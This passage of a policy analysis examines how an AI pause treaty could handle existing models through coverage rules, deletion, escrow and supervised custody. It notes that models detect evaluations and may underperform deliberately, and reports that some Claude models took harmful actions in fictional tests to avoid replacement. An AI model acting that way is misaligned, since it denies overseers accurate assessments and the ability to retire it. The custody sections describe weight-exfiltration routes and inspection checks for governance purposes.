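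Later work has not solved this problem. Scher repeated in 2026 that setting an upper bound on a model's abilities is not currently feasible, and added that models increasingly detect when evaluators are testing them. Barnett and Thiergart limit their claim to current methods, in which evaluators infer abilities from behaviour. Their argument would not apply to a reliable method of reading abilities directly from the weights, but no one has developed such a method.

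A test score can therefore be a good reason to cover a model, but it is a poor reason to exempt one. Barnett and Thiergart recommend setting conservative thresholds to allow for this, and the thresholds may have to be very low. Suppose models become a concern when they can complete half of a set of research tasks. If better tools could raise a model's success rate fourteenfold, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, the threshold would have to be about 3.5%. Few recent models that can program at all would probably score below that.

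### Training computation as a substitute

Training computation is an attractive substitute for a test score because better tools and deliberate underperformance do not change it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities in advance. Inspectors can test a retained model rather than predict what it can do, but they still cannot rule out abilities that the tests don't reveal.

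The substitute loses accuracy as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 two years later with about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A line at 10²⁴ would cover DeepSeek-V3 but exempt the new model. Negotiators could correct for this by making the line depend on the training date. For a model trained t years after the reference date, and a yearly saving of r, the line would be

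$$C(t)=\frac{10^{24}}{r^{t}}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The hard part is choosing r. If r is 3, the yearly saving that Scher and colleagues use, the line after one year would be 3.3 × 10²³. If r is 60, the highest estimate that Barnett cites, the line would be 1.7 × 10²², close to the level at which monitoring of new runs would start under the MIRI draft.

A computation threshold also doesn't account for what a model learned. A large model of weather or protein structures could exceed it and still be useless for writing training code. For models trained under an agreement, Scher gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5% of the training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on AI research tests. To apply the data limit to a retained model, inspectors would need the original training data and a way to confirm that it produced the model's weights. Scher thinks the existing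 methods for confirming this are not ready for use.

### Named lists and allowlists

A treaty could instead name the models it covers. Operators would then know exactly what they may not run. In 2025, a list of the models above 10²⁴ FLOP would have had only 50 to 100 entries. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists precursor chemicals that states must control. But a chemical has a fixed structure, whereas anyone can alter a few of a model's weights so that the file no longer matches the listed one but works just as well. The list would therefore also have to cover derivatives, meaning models made by modifying, compressing or merging a listed model. Inspectors would have to establish whether a model derives from a listed one, which may be difficult if its owner denies it.

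An allowlist covers every model except those that examiners have cleared. Scher considers this the natural choice when abilities are hard to verify, because an unknown model stays restricted until someone makes a case for it. The examiners then face the upper-bound problem when they decide what evidence is good enough. Scher mentions filtering the training data, removing the ability after training, training the model to refuse such work, and testing, but says none of these is robust yet.

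Examiners might start with very small, specialised or old models. Many people have already tried to get useful work out of old open-weight models. Their failures do not prove that these models lack research ability, but they are broader evidence than one laboratory's tests. Enforcement would also be difficult, because chips would have to confirm which model they were running.

The choice between the two lists also affects the leading states' power. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each have a veto. With a named list, either could protect its own companies by refusing to add their models, which would probably leave gaps in coverage. With an allowlist, either could keep the other's models out of use by refusing to clear them. This could turn safety decisions into trade disputes, although each side would also have a reason to clear the other's commercial models in return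 for clearance of its own.

### Four hard cases

The table shows whether each rule would cover four kinds of model that are likely to cause disputes.

| Model | Test score | Training computation | Named list | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong general coding model | Yes | Usually | Once listed | Unless cleared |
| Small model distilled from a large one | If inspectors test it well | Often not | Only if the list includes derivatives | Unless cleared |
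| Undeclared internal model | No, because nobody can test it | In law, if it is above the line | No | In law |
| Weak model with better tools or more running time | Only after a new test | No, if it is below the line | No, if unlisted | Not if already cleared |

The main difficulty with covering the strong coding model is the economic cost. A model that can fix an online shop's code can also fix a training program, so no test score can separate the two abilities. A rule strict enough to limit AI research would therefore cover some of the most valuable retained models. Governments might accept restrictions on how people use such a model more readily than its withdrawal.

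Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as inference, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. Training a published 8-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of a larger model's research work would take 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about eight hours on sixteen H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed. If the small model's developer had trained it on ten trillion tokens, its total training compute, including the distillation, would be about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of the 10²⁴ line.

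This total leaves out the computation that went into the larger model. Negotiators could include it by treating a distilled model as if it had used as much computation as its teacher, but that rule would be hard to enforce because text carries no reliable record of which model wrote it. It is also uncertain how much of the teacher's skill such a small model would retain. Scher expects small models that run on consumer hardware to be especially hard to detect, so even one that retained only part of that skill would be a problem for inspectors.

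A rule based on a score or a named list would miss an undeclared internal model, because inspectors would not know it exists. The other two rules would at least make using it illegal, which gives staff a clear violation to report. The best time to find such models is before the pause, while developers still need large clusters to train them. Barnett recommends that governments protect whistleblowers and require developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware. A treaty could then start with an inventory of past training runs, drawn from these reports, and require an account of each resulting model.

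Better tools can also make a correct decision wrong later. After examiners carefully test and clear a model, someone could publish software that makes it several times more effective. Clearance would therefore have to expire, and examiners would have to retest the model with the latest tools before renewing it. The parties could also restrict research on the tools. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues want the research ban to include better algorithms for inference, but their definition of frontier methods excludes prompting, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover agent software. Running a model for longer requires no new research, so only a limit on use could address it.

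Each rule misses some models that another would catch, so combining them makes more sense than relying on one. A model could be presumed covered if its training computation exceeded a threshold adjusted for the training date. Smaller models could be added if tests showed they were capable, and coverage could extend to modified and distilled versions of covered models. To exempt a model above the threshold, its owner would have to offer evidence beyond a low test score, for example that its training data contained almost no code. Small models with undiscovered abilities would still fall outside the treaty.

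### What current models can do

The answer for today's models depends on where the line goes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a paper from June 2026 in which Anthropic reported on the use of its model Claude inside the company. The Decoder put the share of code at over 90% in its headline. Either figure says little about how much faster research has become, because writing code is only part of the work. Anthropic found that human review of the code had become the bottleneck, an example of what engineers call Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole speeds up by

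$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If coding took half of researchers' time and became ten times faster, research as a whole would go 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

Later reports cover research tasks as well as code. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, though over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

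Both companies were measuring themselves and had commercial reasons to report progress. METR's finding in November that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast is therefore more informative, though Anthropic is unusually well placed to benefit from such help. But Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far gains on tests lead to real productivity, and in the experiment with OpenAI's Codex agent, poor experimental design held the research back even on better chips.

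None of this shows that current models meet Scher's standard of making human experts unnecessary. The Decoder reports that Anthropic places itself in a scenario where efficiency keeps rising but humans still set the direction. Reconstruction requires less of a model, because a violator's experts can set the direction and leave much of the engineering to it. The strongest current models probably meet a threshold based on that kind of help. However, nobody has published a direct test with a small, isolated team, and a violator limited to open-weight models might get less help than Anthropic's staff do. The US and Chinese governments might not face that limit, since both countries have leading developers.

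### Whether a pause can still come first

In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a pause that would allow continued use of existing models. They reasoned that these models contributed little to AI research, and that inference is hard to monitor and open weights are hard to recall. They also wanted the pause to begin before developers built systems able to automate AI research, and cited independent forecasts with median dates between 2028 and 2033 for such systems.

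The claim that existing models contribute little has held up least well. It may still be true of many of the models that existed in August 2025, but a pause starting now would leave much stronger ones in use. The points about inspection and open weights still hold, but they are now reasons for concern. Nobody could monitor what people did with the models, which mattered little when the models were weak. Scher himself now expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force.

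Barnett concludes that the pause has to come before research-capable models exist, because once a developer has trained one, nobody can prove to other states that every copy is gone. He therefore considers developing such a model almost impossible to reverse, unlike a state's refusal to accept inspections, which he considers reversible. He also thinks developers will be especially tempted to build models that automate research, because their danger is less obvious than that of models that can cause harm directly.

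The upper-bound problem strengthens his case for acting early. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a government could fail if it waited to stop until tests detected a weaker, precursor ability. The dangerous ability might follow before the next scheduled test, or both might appear together. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could start a dangerous cycle of AI development on its own. Governments might therefore learn where the limit was only after a model had passed it.

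His argument has a problem that he acknowledges only in part. If the limit is invisible, a cautious government cannot know whether it has stopped early enough, and the same reasoning would have justified a pause in almost any recent year. The argument also fits poorly with his own plan, which permits inference on existing systems because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. His definition includes models that can substantially help to develop dangerous ones, and the evidence from Anthropic makes that exemption hard to defend for the strongest models of late 2026.

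A sceptic would reply that present models still add too little to matter. This view rests on three claims. The first is that research depends more on experiments than on labour, which remains open because one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates supports it and the other contradicts it. The second is that agents still choose and design experiments badly. The Codex experiment supports this, although its results may soon be out of date. The third is that producing a lot of code is not the same as making progress. Amdahl's law supports this, but METR's finding is evidence that AI help has produced real progress in at least one laboratory.

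The sceptic's case is also weaker for reconstruction, because a model that is a mediocre researcher could still save a violator months of engineering. The comparison of engineering teams with and without a model would test this directly. If the teams with the model finished only slightly sooner, the parties could leave existing models alone, as Scher and colleagues proposed. If they finished in half the time, it would be too late for a pause to prevent the first models that matter for reconstruction. A pause could still prevent stronger models, but the parties would also need terms for existing ones.

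## Deletion and escrow: taking the weights out of use

The most direct way to stop a violator from using a retained model is to take the weights away from everyone, by deleting them or placing them in escrow. Either works only if no usable copy remains elsewhere, so other governments most need to know whether a second copy exists.

### Where the copies are

Barnett explains that during training, developers typically keep many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints, snapshots they can return to if something goes wrong. A deletion order has to cover these checkpoints as well as the final weights, because a late checkpoint is nearly as useful as the finished model. Suppose a developer has a checkpoint from a run of DeepSeek-V3's size, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with 3% of the training left to do. Finishing the run would take 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the MIRI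 draft's cap on further training of old models but would still require inspectors' approval. Sixteen uninspected H100s could finish it secretly in about 66 days.

A model has many copies once it is on sale. The developer loads the weights onto every group of chips that answers customers' requests, so ten thousand H100s working in groups of sixteen would hold 625 copies. The developer also keeps backups, preferably in other buildings. Other companies may host the model too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page that tells customers when Claude models go out of service, says that platforms run by Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates. An order to delete Claude would have to cover those companies as well.

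These copies should all appear in somebody's records, but stolen copies do not. A 1 TB file, the size of the largest open-weight models, can be transferred over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours and fits on a portable drive. The theft may also have happened years before any inspector arrived.

Distilled models are a further problem, because deleting a large model does not affect a small one trained on its output. Ten billion tokens of output take up about 40 GB as plain text, so a party can store them, delete the large model in front of inspectors and train the small one after the deadline.

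The model's output is also valuable in itself, and neither deletion nor escrow affects what the model has already written. If a treaty gave companies 120 days to hand over weights (the period the MIRI draft allows for declaring chips), a company with 10,000 H100s and a model with 50 billion active parameters could generate about 25 trillion tokens in that time, at the utilization measured on the AMD server. The output could include a complete, tested and documented training program.

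### What a proof of erasure shows

When a user deletes a file, the computer normally just marks the space as free, and the data stay there until something overwrites them. An inspector who wants proof that the weights are gone can disconnect the device from any network, send it as much random data as its memory can hold, and then ask for the data back. Nobody can compress random data, so the device can return all of it only by storing all of it, which leaves no room for the weights. Cryptographers call this a proof of secure erasure.

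The inspector does not have to read everything back. Suppose an operator tries to keep a 1 TB model on a 100 TB storage system. The system then has room for only 99% of the random data. If the inspector asks for 1,000 blocks chosen at random, the chance that the system still has all of them is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.004\%.$$

The method works only if the device cannot pass the data to another machine and fetch it back, which is why the inspector disconnects it, and if the inspector knows how much memory the device really has. Solid-state drives contain spare capacity that the computer cannot normally address, and a 100 TB system could easily have several terabytes of it, enough to hold the model. Shredding the drives avoids both problems, but the owner loses the drives. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI chips, under which a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one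 until inspectors have certified its destruction.

Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only the device being inspected. If inspectors had an independent 99% chance of finding each of the 625 copies in the example above, they would find all of them only about 0.2% of the time. A cooperative company could raise the chance for each copy close to 100% by opening its records. But wiping the declared machines does not make a deliberately hidden copy any easier to find.

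### Looking for undeclared copies

Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem", partly because of the number of copies and partly because records of copying could be incomplete. He imagines a developer who has kept tamper-proof logs throughout training. The logs would record every copy made through the normal software, but someone might still extract the weights by a side-channel attack, which means working out what a chip is processing from physical traces such as its power consumption. This would be difficult for outsiders but much easier for the developer, who owns the building and the chips and whose honesty is in question. A state that had really deleted every copy might therefore have no way of proving it.

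Barnett says only that such an attack could succeed. He does not report that anyone has extracted a frontier model this way, and the attack might become impractical with future hardware. For models that already exist, the argument hardly depends on the attack, because tamper-proof logs would have had to begin before the first checkpoint, and a treaty cannot create them afterwards.

Declarations and ordinary company records are still useful. If a government has signed a list of its models and their locations, any other copy that inspectors find is a clear violation. Inspectors can also compare the list with cloud contracts, storage bills and staff accounts. However, this evidence only covers copies that passed through a company's normal business, not one kept on a drive in an intelligence agency's safe.

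Inspections have the same weakness. How much a clean inspection should reassure a rival depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a hidden copy if there was one. Let h be the rival's initial estimate that a hidden copy exists, and d the chance that inspectors would find it. After they find nothing, the estimate falls to

$$\frac{h(1-d)}{1-hd}.$$

Suppose h, the probability that a hidden copy exists, is 30% before an inspection. If inspectors would find a hidden copy 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 8%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, which seems more realistic for a single drive, the estimate falls only to about 28%.

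Informants look more promising. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, and note that both have strong precedent. Barnett adds the option of resident inspectors, who would work permanently at a developer's offices, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power stations. The value of these measures depends on how many people know about a hidden copy. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year. Over ten years, the chance that someone reports it is 45% if three people know and 87% if ten do. In practice a government would choose loyal people and watch them, so the true figures could be much lower.

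Storing a copy of a model takes fewer people than using one. Three officials can keep a drive in a safe, but a project that rebuilds training methods also needs engineers, chips and managers. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a hidden model that is in use than one that is only stored. So deletion has some value even though nobody can prove it is complete. A company that today lets thousands of employees use a model for research would, if it secretly kept a copy, have to limit its use to a small group with fewer chips and a constant risk of a leak.

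Inspectors would still be needed after deletion. Barnett thinks that once a dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor the developer's inference and watch for attempts to exfiltrate the weights. He warns that even this may fail, since the weights could have been exfiltrated before monitoring began.

### Open weights

Searching for hidden copies makes little sense for open-weight models, because anyone may already have one. Scher and colleagues would therefore let people keep using these models. Governments could order download sites to remove the files and forbid cloud companies from offering them, which would stop most casual use. These measures would not affect a state that had already saved the files, as any state planning to violate the treaty would have done.

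Barnett discusses a middle case, in which a developer has shared weights with a limited group but not the public. Authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

Some open-weight models are large and current. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both several times the threshold above which new training would be banned. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026. Many of the strongest Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, are open, so seven months is a reasonable first guess at the gap between closed and open models, though the two gaps are not quite the same.

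The size of this gap limits what deletion or escrow can achieve. The party in the earlier example needs eighteen months to recover its training methods without a model's help, and six with the best retained model. If it would need eight months with the best open-weight model, removing every closed model, including any hidden copies, would add only two months. If the open model were much worse and the party needed fifteen months with it, removing the closed models would add nine. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. A seven-month lag suggests the first, unless some ability that matters for reconstruction appeared during those seven months.

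A pause would tend to preserve the gap between open and closed models, because developers of open models could not lawfully train much larger ones. But a single leak would permanently close it for everyone. An employee who objected to deleting a model could defeat the plan by publishing its weights the week before. A treaty would therefore have to forbid new releases well before the deletion date, ideally from the start of negotiations. Both leading powers would also have to accept unequal losses. The companies with the best closed models, mostly American, would lose them, while the best Chinese open-weight models would stay on hard drives around the world. Since the United States would have a veto, it might well insist on compensation.

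### What deletion costs

AI companies already retire models routinely. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after releasing it. Businesses can evidently move their software to another model within months. But today they move to a newer and usually better model, whereas a deletion treaty would force them onto a weaker one. The loss would be greatest in software development, because the treaty would cover the strongest coding models.

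Deleting the strongest models could make a treaty's own exit conditions harder to meet. Scher and colleagues would lift their pause only after meeting conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Finke sketches possible tests of progress. One would require researchers to explain the outputs of a model above a set level of capability completely, in terms of features people can understand. Another would require a capable model to produce no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it. Nobody could train a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP during the pause, so models kept from before it might be the only suitable subjects for this work.

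Deletion would also conflict with a commitment by Anthropic, a leading developer. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as it exists. It reasoned that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models had also taken harmful actions to avoid replacement, and the company hoped that a less final form of retirement would reduce such behaviour. Its most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

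*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, contains the current wording of the company's promise to preserve model weights. The promise has an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and a law implementing a deletion treaty would fall under it. Anthropic also says it will try to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. Deletion would still make it impossible to revive old models one day, which is one of Anthropic's stated aims, and staff who care about that aim might resist. Escrow would be easier to reconcile with the promise because it keeps the weights.

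Escrow ends a model's use just as deletion does, so it would not satisfy everyone who objects to retirement. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to ending that use. She argues on behalf of a small research group that retiring models is disrespectful to them and may damage the alignment of later ones. Her evidence is largely models' statements about their own retirement, which are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* concedes that models' answers in its own interviews can depend on the context.

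Despite these drawbacks, deletion prevents anyone from later deciding to release the model. No official holds a key to the weights, and no company can lobby for their return. How permanent this is depends on whether someone can retrain the model. Ten thousand H100s could repeat a run of DeepSeek-V3's size in days if someone still had the data and the methods. During a long pause, that knowledge may fade, and the deleted model can no longer help anyone recover it. Deletion is therefore most useful early, when the parties expect the knowledge to fade faster than a violator can rebuild it without the model's help.

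### How escrow would work

Storing weights is cheap. At 1 TB each, the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 would all fit on the drives of one large storage server. Keeping models available to users is more expensive. Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, which is why it has kept Claude Opus 3 available after retirement but has not promised the same for others. Escrow requires only storage and a way to prevent any one party from accessing the weights alone.

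Encryption provides most of the protection. A computer scrambles the file using a key, a random number too large to guess, and the file is useless without the key. The parties then divide the key so that a set number of holders must cooperate to recover it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and it uses the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the United States, China and the treaty's technical body each receive a share, and any two of them can open the file. To keep the arithmetic small, let the key be 42, and do all calculations modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The computer picks a random slope, say 30, and draws the line

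$$f(x)=42+30x \pmod{97}.$$

The United States receives the point at x = 1, which is 72. China receives the point at x = 2, which is 5, the remainder when 102 is divided by 97. The technical body receives the point at x = 3, which is 35, the remainder from 132. If the United States and China combine their shares, they find a slope of 5 − 72 = −67, or 30 modulo 97. Subtracting the slope from the American value gives the key, 72 − 30 = 42. Either of the other two pairs would get the same result. The United States alone knows only that the line passes through 72 at x = 1. Exactly one slope fits that point for each possible key from 0 to 96, so its share gives it no information about the key. A real key would have around 77 digits, but the method would be the same.

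The choice of numbers decides who has power over the weights.

| Arrangement | Who can open the file | Who can block release alone | After the loss of one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two: United States and China | Both together | Either | Nobody can ever open it |
| Two of three: with the technical body | Any two | Nobody | The other two still can |
| Three of three | All together | Any of them | Nobody can ever open it |

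The two-of-three arrangement conflicts with the vetoes that the MIRI draft gives the United States and China. The technical body and China could use their two shares to open an American model over American objections. This would break the treaty but would be technically possible. Under the arrangements that do give each power a veto, a government could make the weights permanently unrecoverable by destroying its share. Each government could guard against accidental loss by storing spare copies of its own share, but more copies would give spies more opportunities to steal it.

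Whoever creates the key sees all of it before dividing it, and could write it down. To prevent this, the parties could create the key on a simple computer that both governments have examined, then destroy the computer. For the two-of-two arrangement, each government can instead encrypt the file in turn with its own key, so that nobody ever holds both keys.

Once the file is encrypted, theft matters much less, so the parties can keep several copies in different countries. Physical seals and cameras then mainly show that nobody has damaged or replaced the file. They also give some protection if someone later finds a weakness in the encryption.

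The parties also have to check that the file contains the declared model rather than random data. They can compute a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the weights then serving customers. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on AI chips that run only code both sides have approved and reveal no sensitive data to either. Inspectors could use these areas to confirm that a model is the one the developer trained or deployed, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not resist a determined government. If the model is on public sale, inspectors could also put the same questions to the sealed copy and to the public service just before the service closes, and compare the answers.

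Checking that escrowed weights are genuine is of limited use against cheats, because a violator can submit the real weights and keep a copy. For a government that trusts only what it can verify, escrow therefore has the same gap as deletion, since neither is strong evidence that no other copies exist. The check mainly protects people who will want the model back, such as researchers, customers and the owner.

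### Releasing the weights

Escrow also raises the problem of who decides when to release the weights. Finke studied how agreements to limit AI might end. He surveyed treaties on nuclear, biological and naval arms and on the environment, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly contain rules for what happens if one state wants to leave. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

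If the parties quarrel and let Finke's agreement lapse, the limits disappear, whereas weights locked with a key that both parties must use would stay locked. A state could then be free of the treaty while its rival still held half the key to its best model. Any government that foresaw this would have a strong reason to keep a secret copy. To avoid that, the treaty would have to specify who gets what back when it ends, and the holders would have to trust each other to comply after cooperation had failed.

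Finke would make it harder still for a single state to withdraw, allowing it only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The notice period has to give members enough time to stay ahead. He notes that four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

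Finke's reasoning concerns buildings. Once escrowed weights come into it, the state of a party's training methods matters as well. Suppose a withdrawing party needs H months to recover its methods by hand, or A months with its old model, and gets the model back after a notice period of n months. If it starts work on the day it gives notice, it completes a fraction n/H by hand and the rest at the higher speed, so the total is

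$$T=n+\left(1-\frac{n}{H}\right)A.$$

On the earlier figures, a party would need eighteen months if the weights stayed sealed and six if it had them from the start. If the weights were returned after Finke's four-month notice period, it would need just under nine months, which would leave other governments about half as long to respond. With the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft, it would need fourteen. A party that had kept a secret copy could start using it at once, or before giving notice, and would need six months or less whatever notice the treaty required.

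Finke's example shows why governments might refuse the simplest answer, which is to keep a withdrawing state's models sealed or destroy them. A state that withdraws because an outsider is catching up wants its best tools immediately, and the other members may want it to have them. If the same state withdraws to race against the other members instead, it should get nothing. The treaty could let the key holders decide whether the reason justifies releasing the weights. But the state's ability to respond to an emergency would then depend on its main rival. A government might tolerate that for a model of moderate value, but would be much less likely to for one it regards as essential to its security.

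Finke expects the parties to relax limits on training gradually. They could also release models from escrow gradually, starting with the oldest and weakest and watching what people did with them. This would reduce the risk, but the parties could not undo a release. Once an owner has the readable weights again, the parties cannot know how many new copies exist, so a second round of escrow would start with the same uncertainty as the first.

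### What arms control can teach

Governments have destroyed weapons under inspection before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that each power had to scrap. Scher and colleagues note that states have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile by July 2023. These cases show that rivals will accept intrusive inspection and give up expensive weapons. Scher and colleagues say that precedents in general show a measure is feasible but do not guarantee that it would work for AI.

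The chemical weapons case also shows what happens when a declaration is incomplete. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but in 2017 international investigators concluded that its government had used sarin again. Inspectors had verified the destruction of the chemicals Syria declared, which told them little about any it hadn't declared. Hiding or remaking a militarily useful quantity of nerve agent takes storage sites, precursor chemicals and a plant. Model weights are easier to hide and reproduce, because a full copy fits on a pocket-sized drive and one command can duplicate it.

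Smallpox is a closer comparison, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of virus from a tiny sample. After the disease was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them away, and the World Health Organization now authorises only two repositories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. It could not verify that no other laboratory still had samples. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some still contained live virus. A few years later, Canadian researchers rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, so even destroying every sample would not rule out the return of smallpox. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed destruction of the two official stocks, partly because researchers want them for work on vaccines and treatments. Negotiators could expect a similar argument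 for keeping escrowed models.

Nuclear safeguards are the obvious model for the sealed storage, but one of their main checks would not detect copied weights. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency close containers with numbered seals that show signs of tampering, and they return to check them. They also weigh and measure nuclear material as it moves through a plant, and if some goes missing, the amounts no longer add up. This accounting would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

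Seals also depend on the owner's continued consent. In December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras at its Yongbyon site and expelled the inspectors, and in January it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their removal alerted other governments, but the seals did not keep North Korea from taking the spent fuel. Encrypted escrow would protect better against seizure, because a state that seized the storage site would still lack the other shares of the key and could not run the model, provided that it had handed over its only copy.

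## Supervised custody: running the models under inspection

Escrow protects weights well because nobody can run them. Supervised custody gives up some of that protection so that people can keep using the models for permitted work in declared facilities under inspection. A bank could still use a strong coding model to maintain its payment software, and safety researchers could still study it, but nobody could lawfully use it to rebuild a training pipeline.

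Supervised custody makes a faster breakout possible. Chips can only run weights they can read, so a government that expelled the inspectors would have a working model and the hardware to run it on the same day. In the earlier example, it would need six months to recover its training methods and would have no notice period to wait out first. However, an owner who can still use a model for ordinary business has less reason to hide a copy than one who must delete it or seal it away.

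Inspectors have to establish that the weights stay inside the facility, that the chips run only the declared model, and that people use it only for permitted work. A gap in any of these checks undermines the others, because people could avoid the filters on their requests by running a second copy in another building, or use the model to write training code inside a sealed one.

### Keeping the weights inside

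Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor all use of a model is to confine its weights to a few closely watched sites. The operator would move the weights to registered data centres and erase the other copies, though nobody could prove that none remained. Inspectors would then try to keep the weights from leaving by searching for portable drives, monitoring the machines with cameras and limiting how much data the network can send.

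They rate the feasibility of this quarantine as "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to five years to design and put in place. "Medium" means it needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, which also assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks.

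A network limit works because a model is much larger than the text it produces. At four bytes per token, 1 GB holds 250 million tokens, about as much as 58 agents write in a day at 50 tokens a second. If a facility could send out only 1 GB a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to send out a 1 TB model, even using the whole connection. Compression could shorten that time. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about one bit each and repair the damage with further training. A 1 TB model stored at one byte per weight would then shrink to 125 GB, which the thief could send out in 125 days.

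Operators also need a fast connection to load a model. In a related scheme, slowing the links between groups of chips would stop the groups from training together. For that scheme, Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that periodically allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Under custody, a thief could copy the weights out during those periods, so the fast link would have to carry data inwards only.

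Custody has to protect the weights from outsiders, as ordinary security does, and also from the company and its government, which own the building, employ the guards and know the machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale of security from earlier research. Level 3 can probably stop cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, and level 5 might stop most of their top-priority ones. A government breaking a pause would presumably make the theft a top priority, so custody of the strongest models would need level 5. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced states even now. Foreign inspectors would therefore need a say in the locks, the software and the choice of staff, which few governments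 would readily accept at their most valuable data centres.

### Checking which model is running

A physically secure facility could still run an undeclared model. Inspectors can test for this by recomputing a sample of the answers the facility produces. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents this method for customers who want to check whether a provider is running the model they paid for.

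A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second computer with the same seed, weights and preceding text should pick the same token. The operator logs every prompt, answer and seed. An inspector selects some of these records at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the declared model. For each logged token, the inspector measures how far its total falls below the highest total in the trusted copy's run.

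Even an honest operator's output will not match the trusted copy's perfectly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with the load on the server. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two or three alternatives. The inspector therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with known honest runs. With 300 tokens, this almost perfectly distinguished a model from a copy of itself compressed to four bits per weight. A different model should be easier to spot. The test is less sensitive when honest operators may use several types of chip, because normal differences then span a wider range.

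The method places almost no burden on the operator beyond keeping the logs. The inspector's computer can process a finished answer in parallel, which Rinberg and colleagues estimate is three to five times faster than writing it. Rechecking 1% of all answers would therefore take about 0.2–0.3% of the computation the facility uses to write them.

One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let an operator prove mathematically that it had run the right model without showing anyone the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite measurements on a 13-billion-parameter model which suggest that proving one 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

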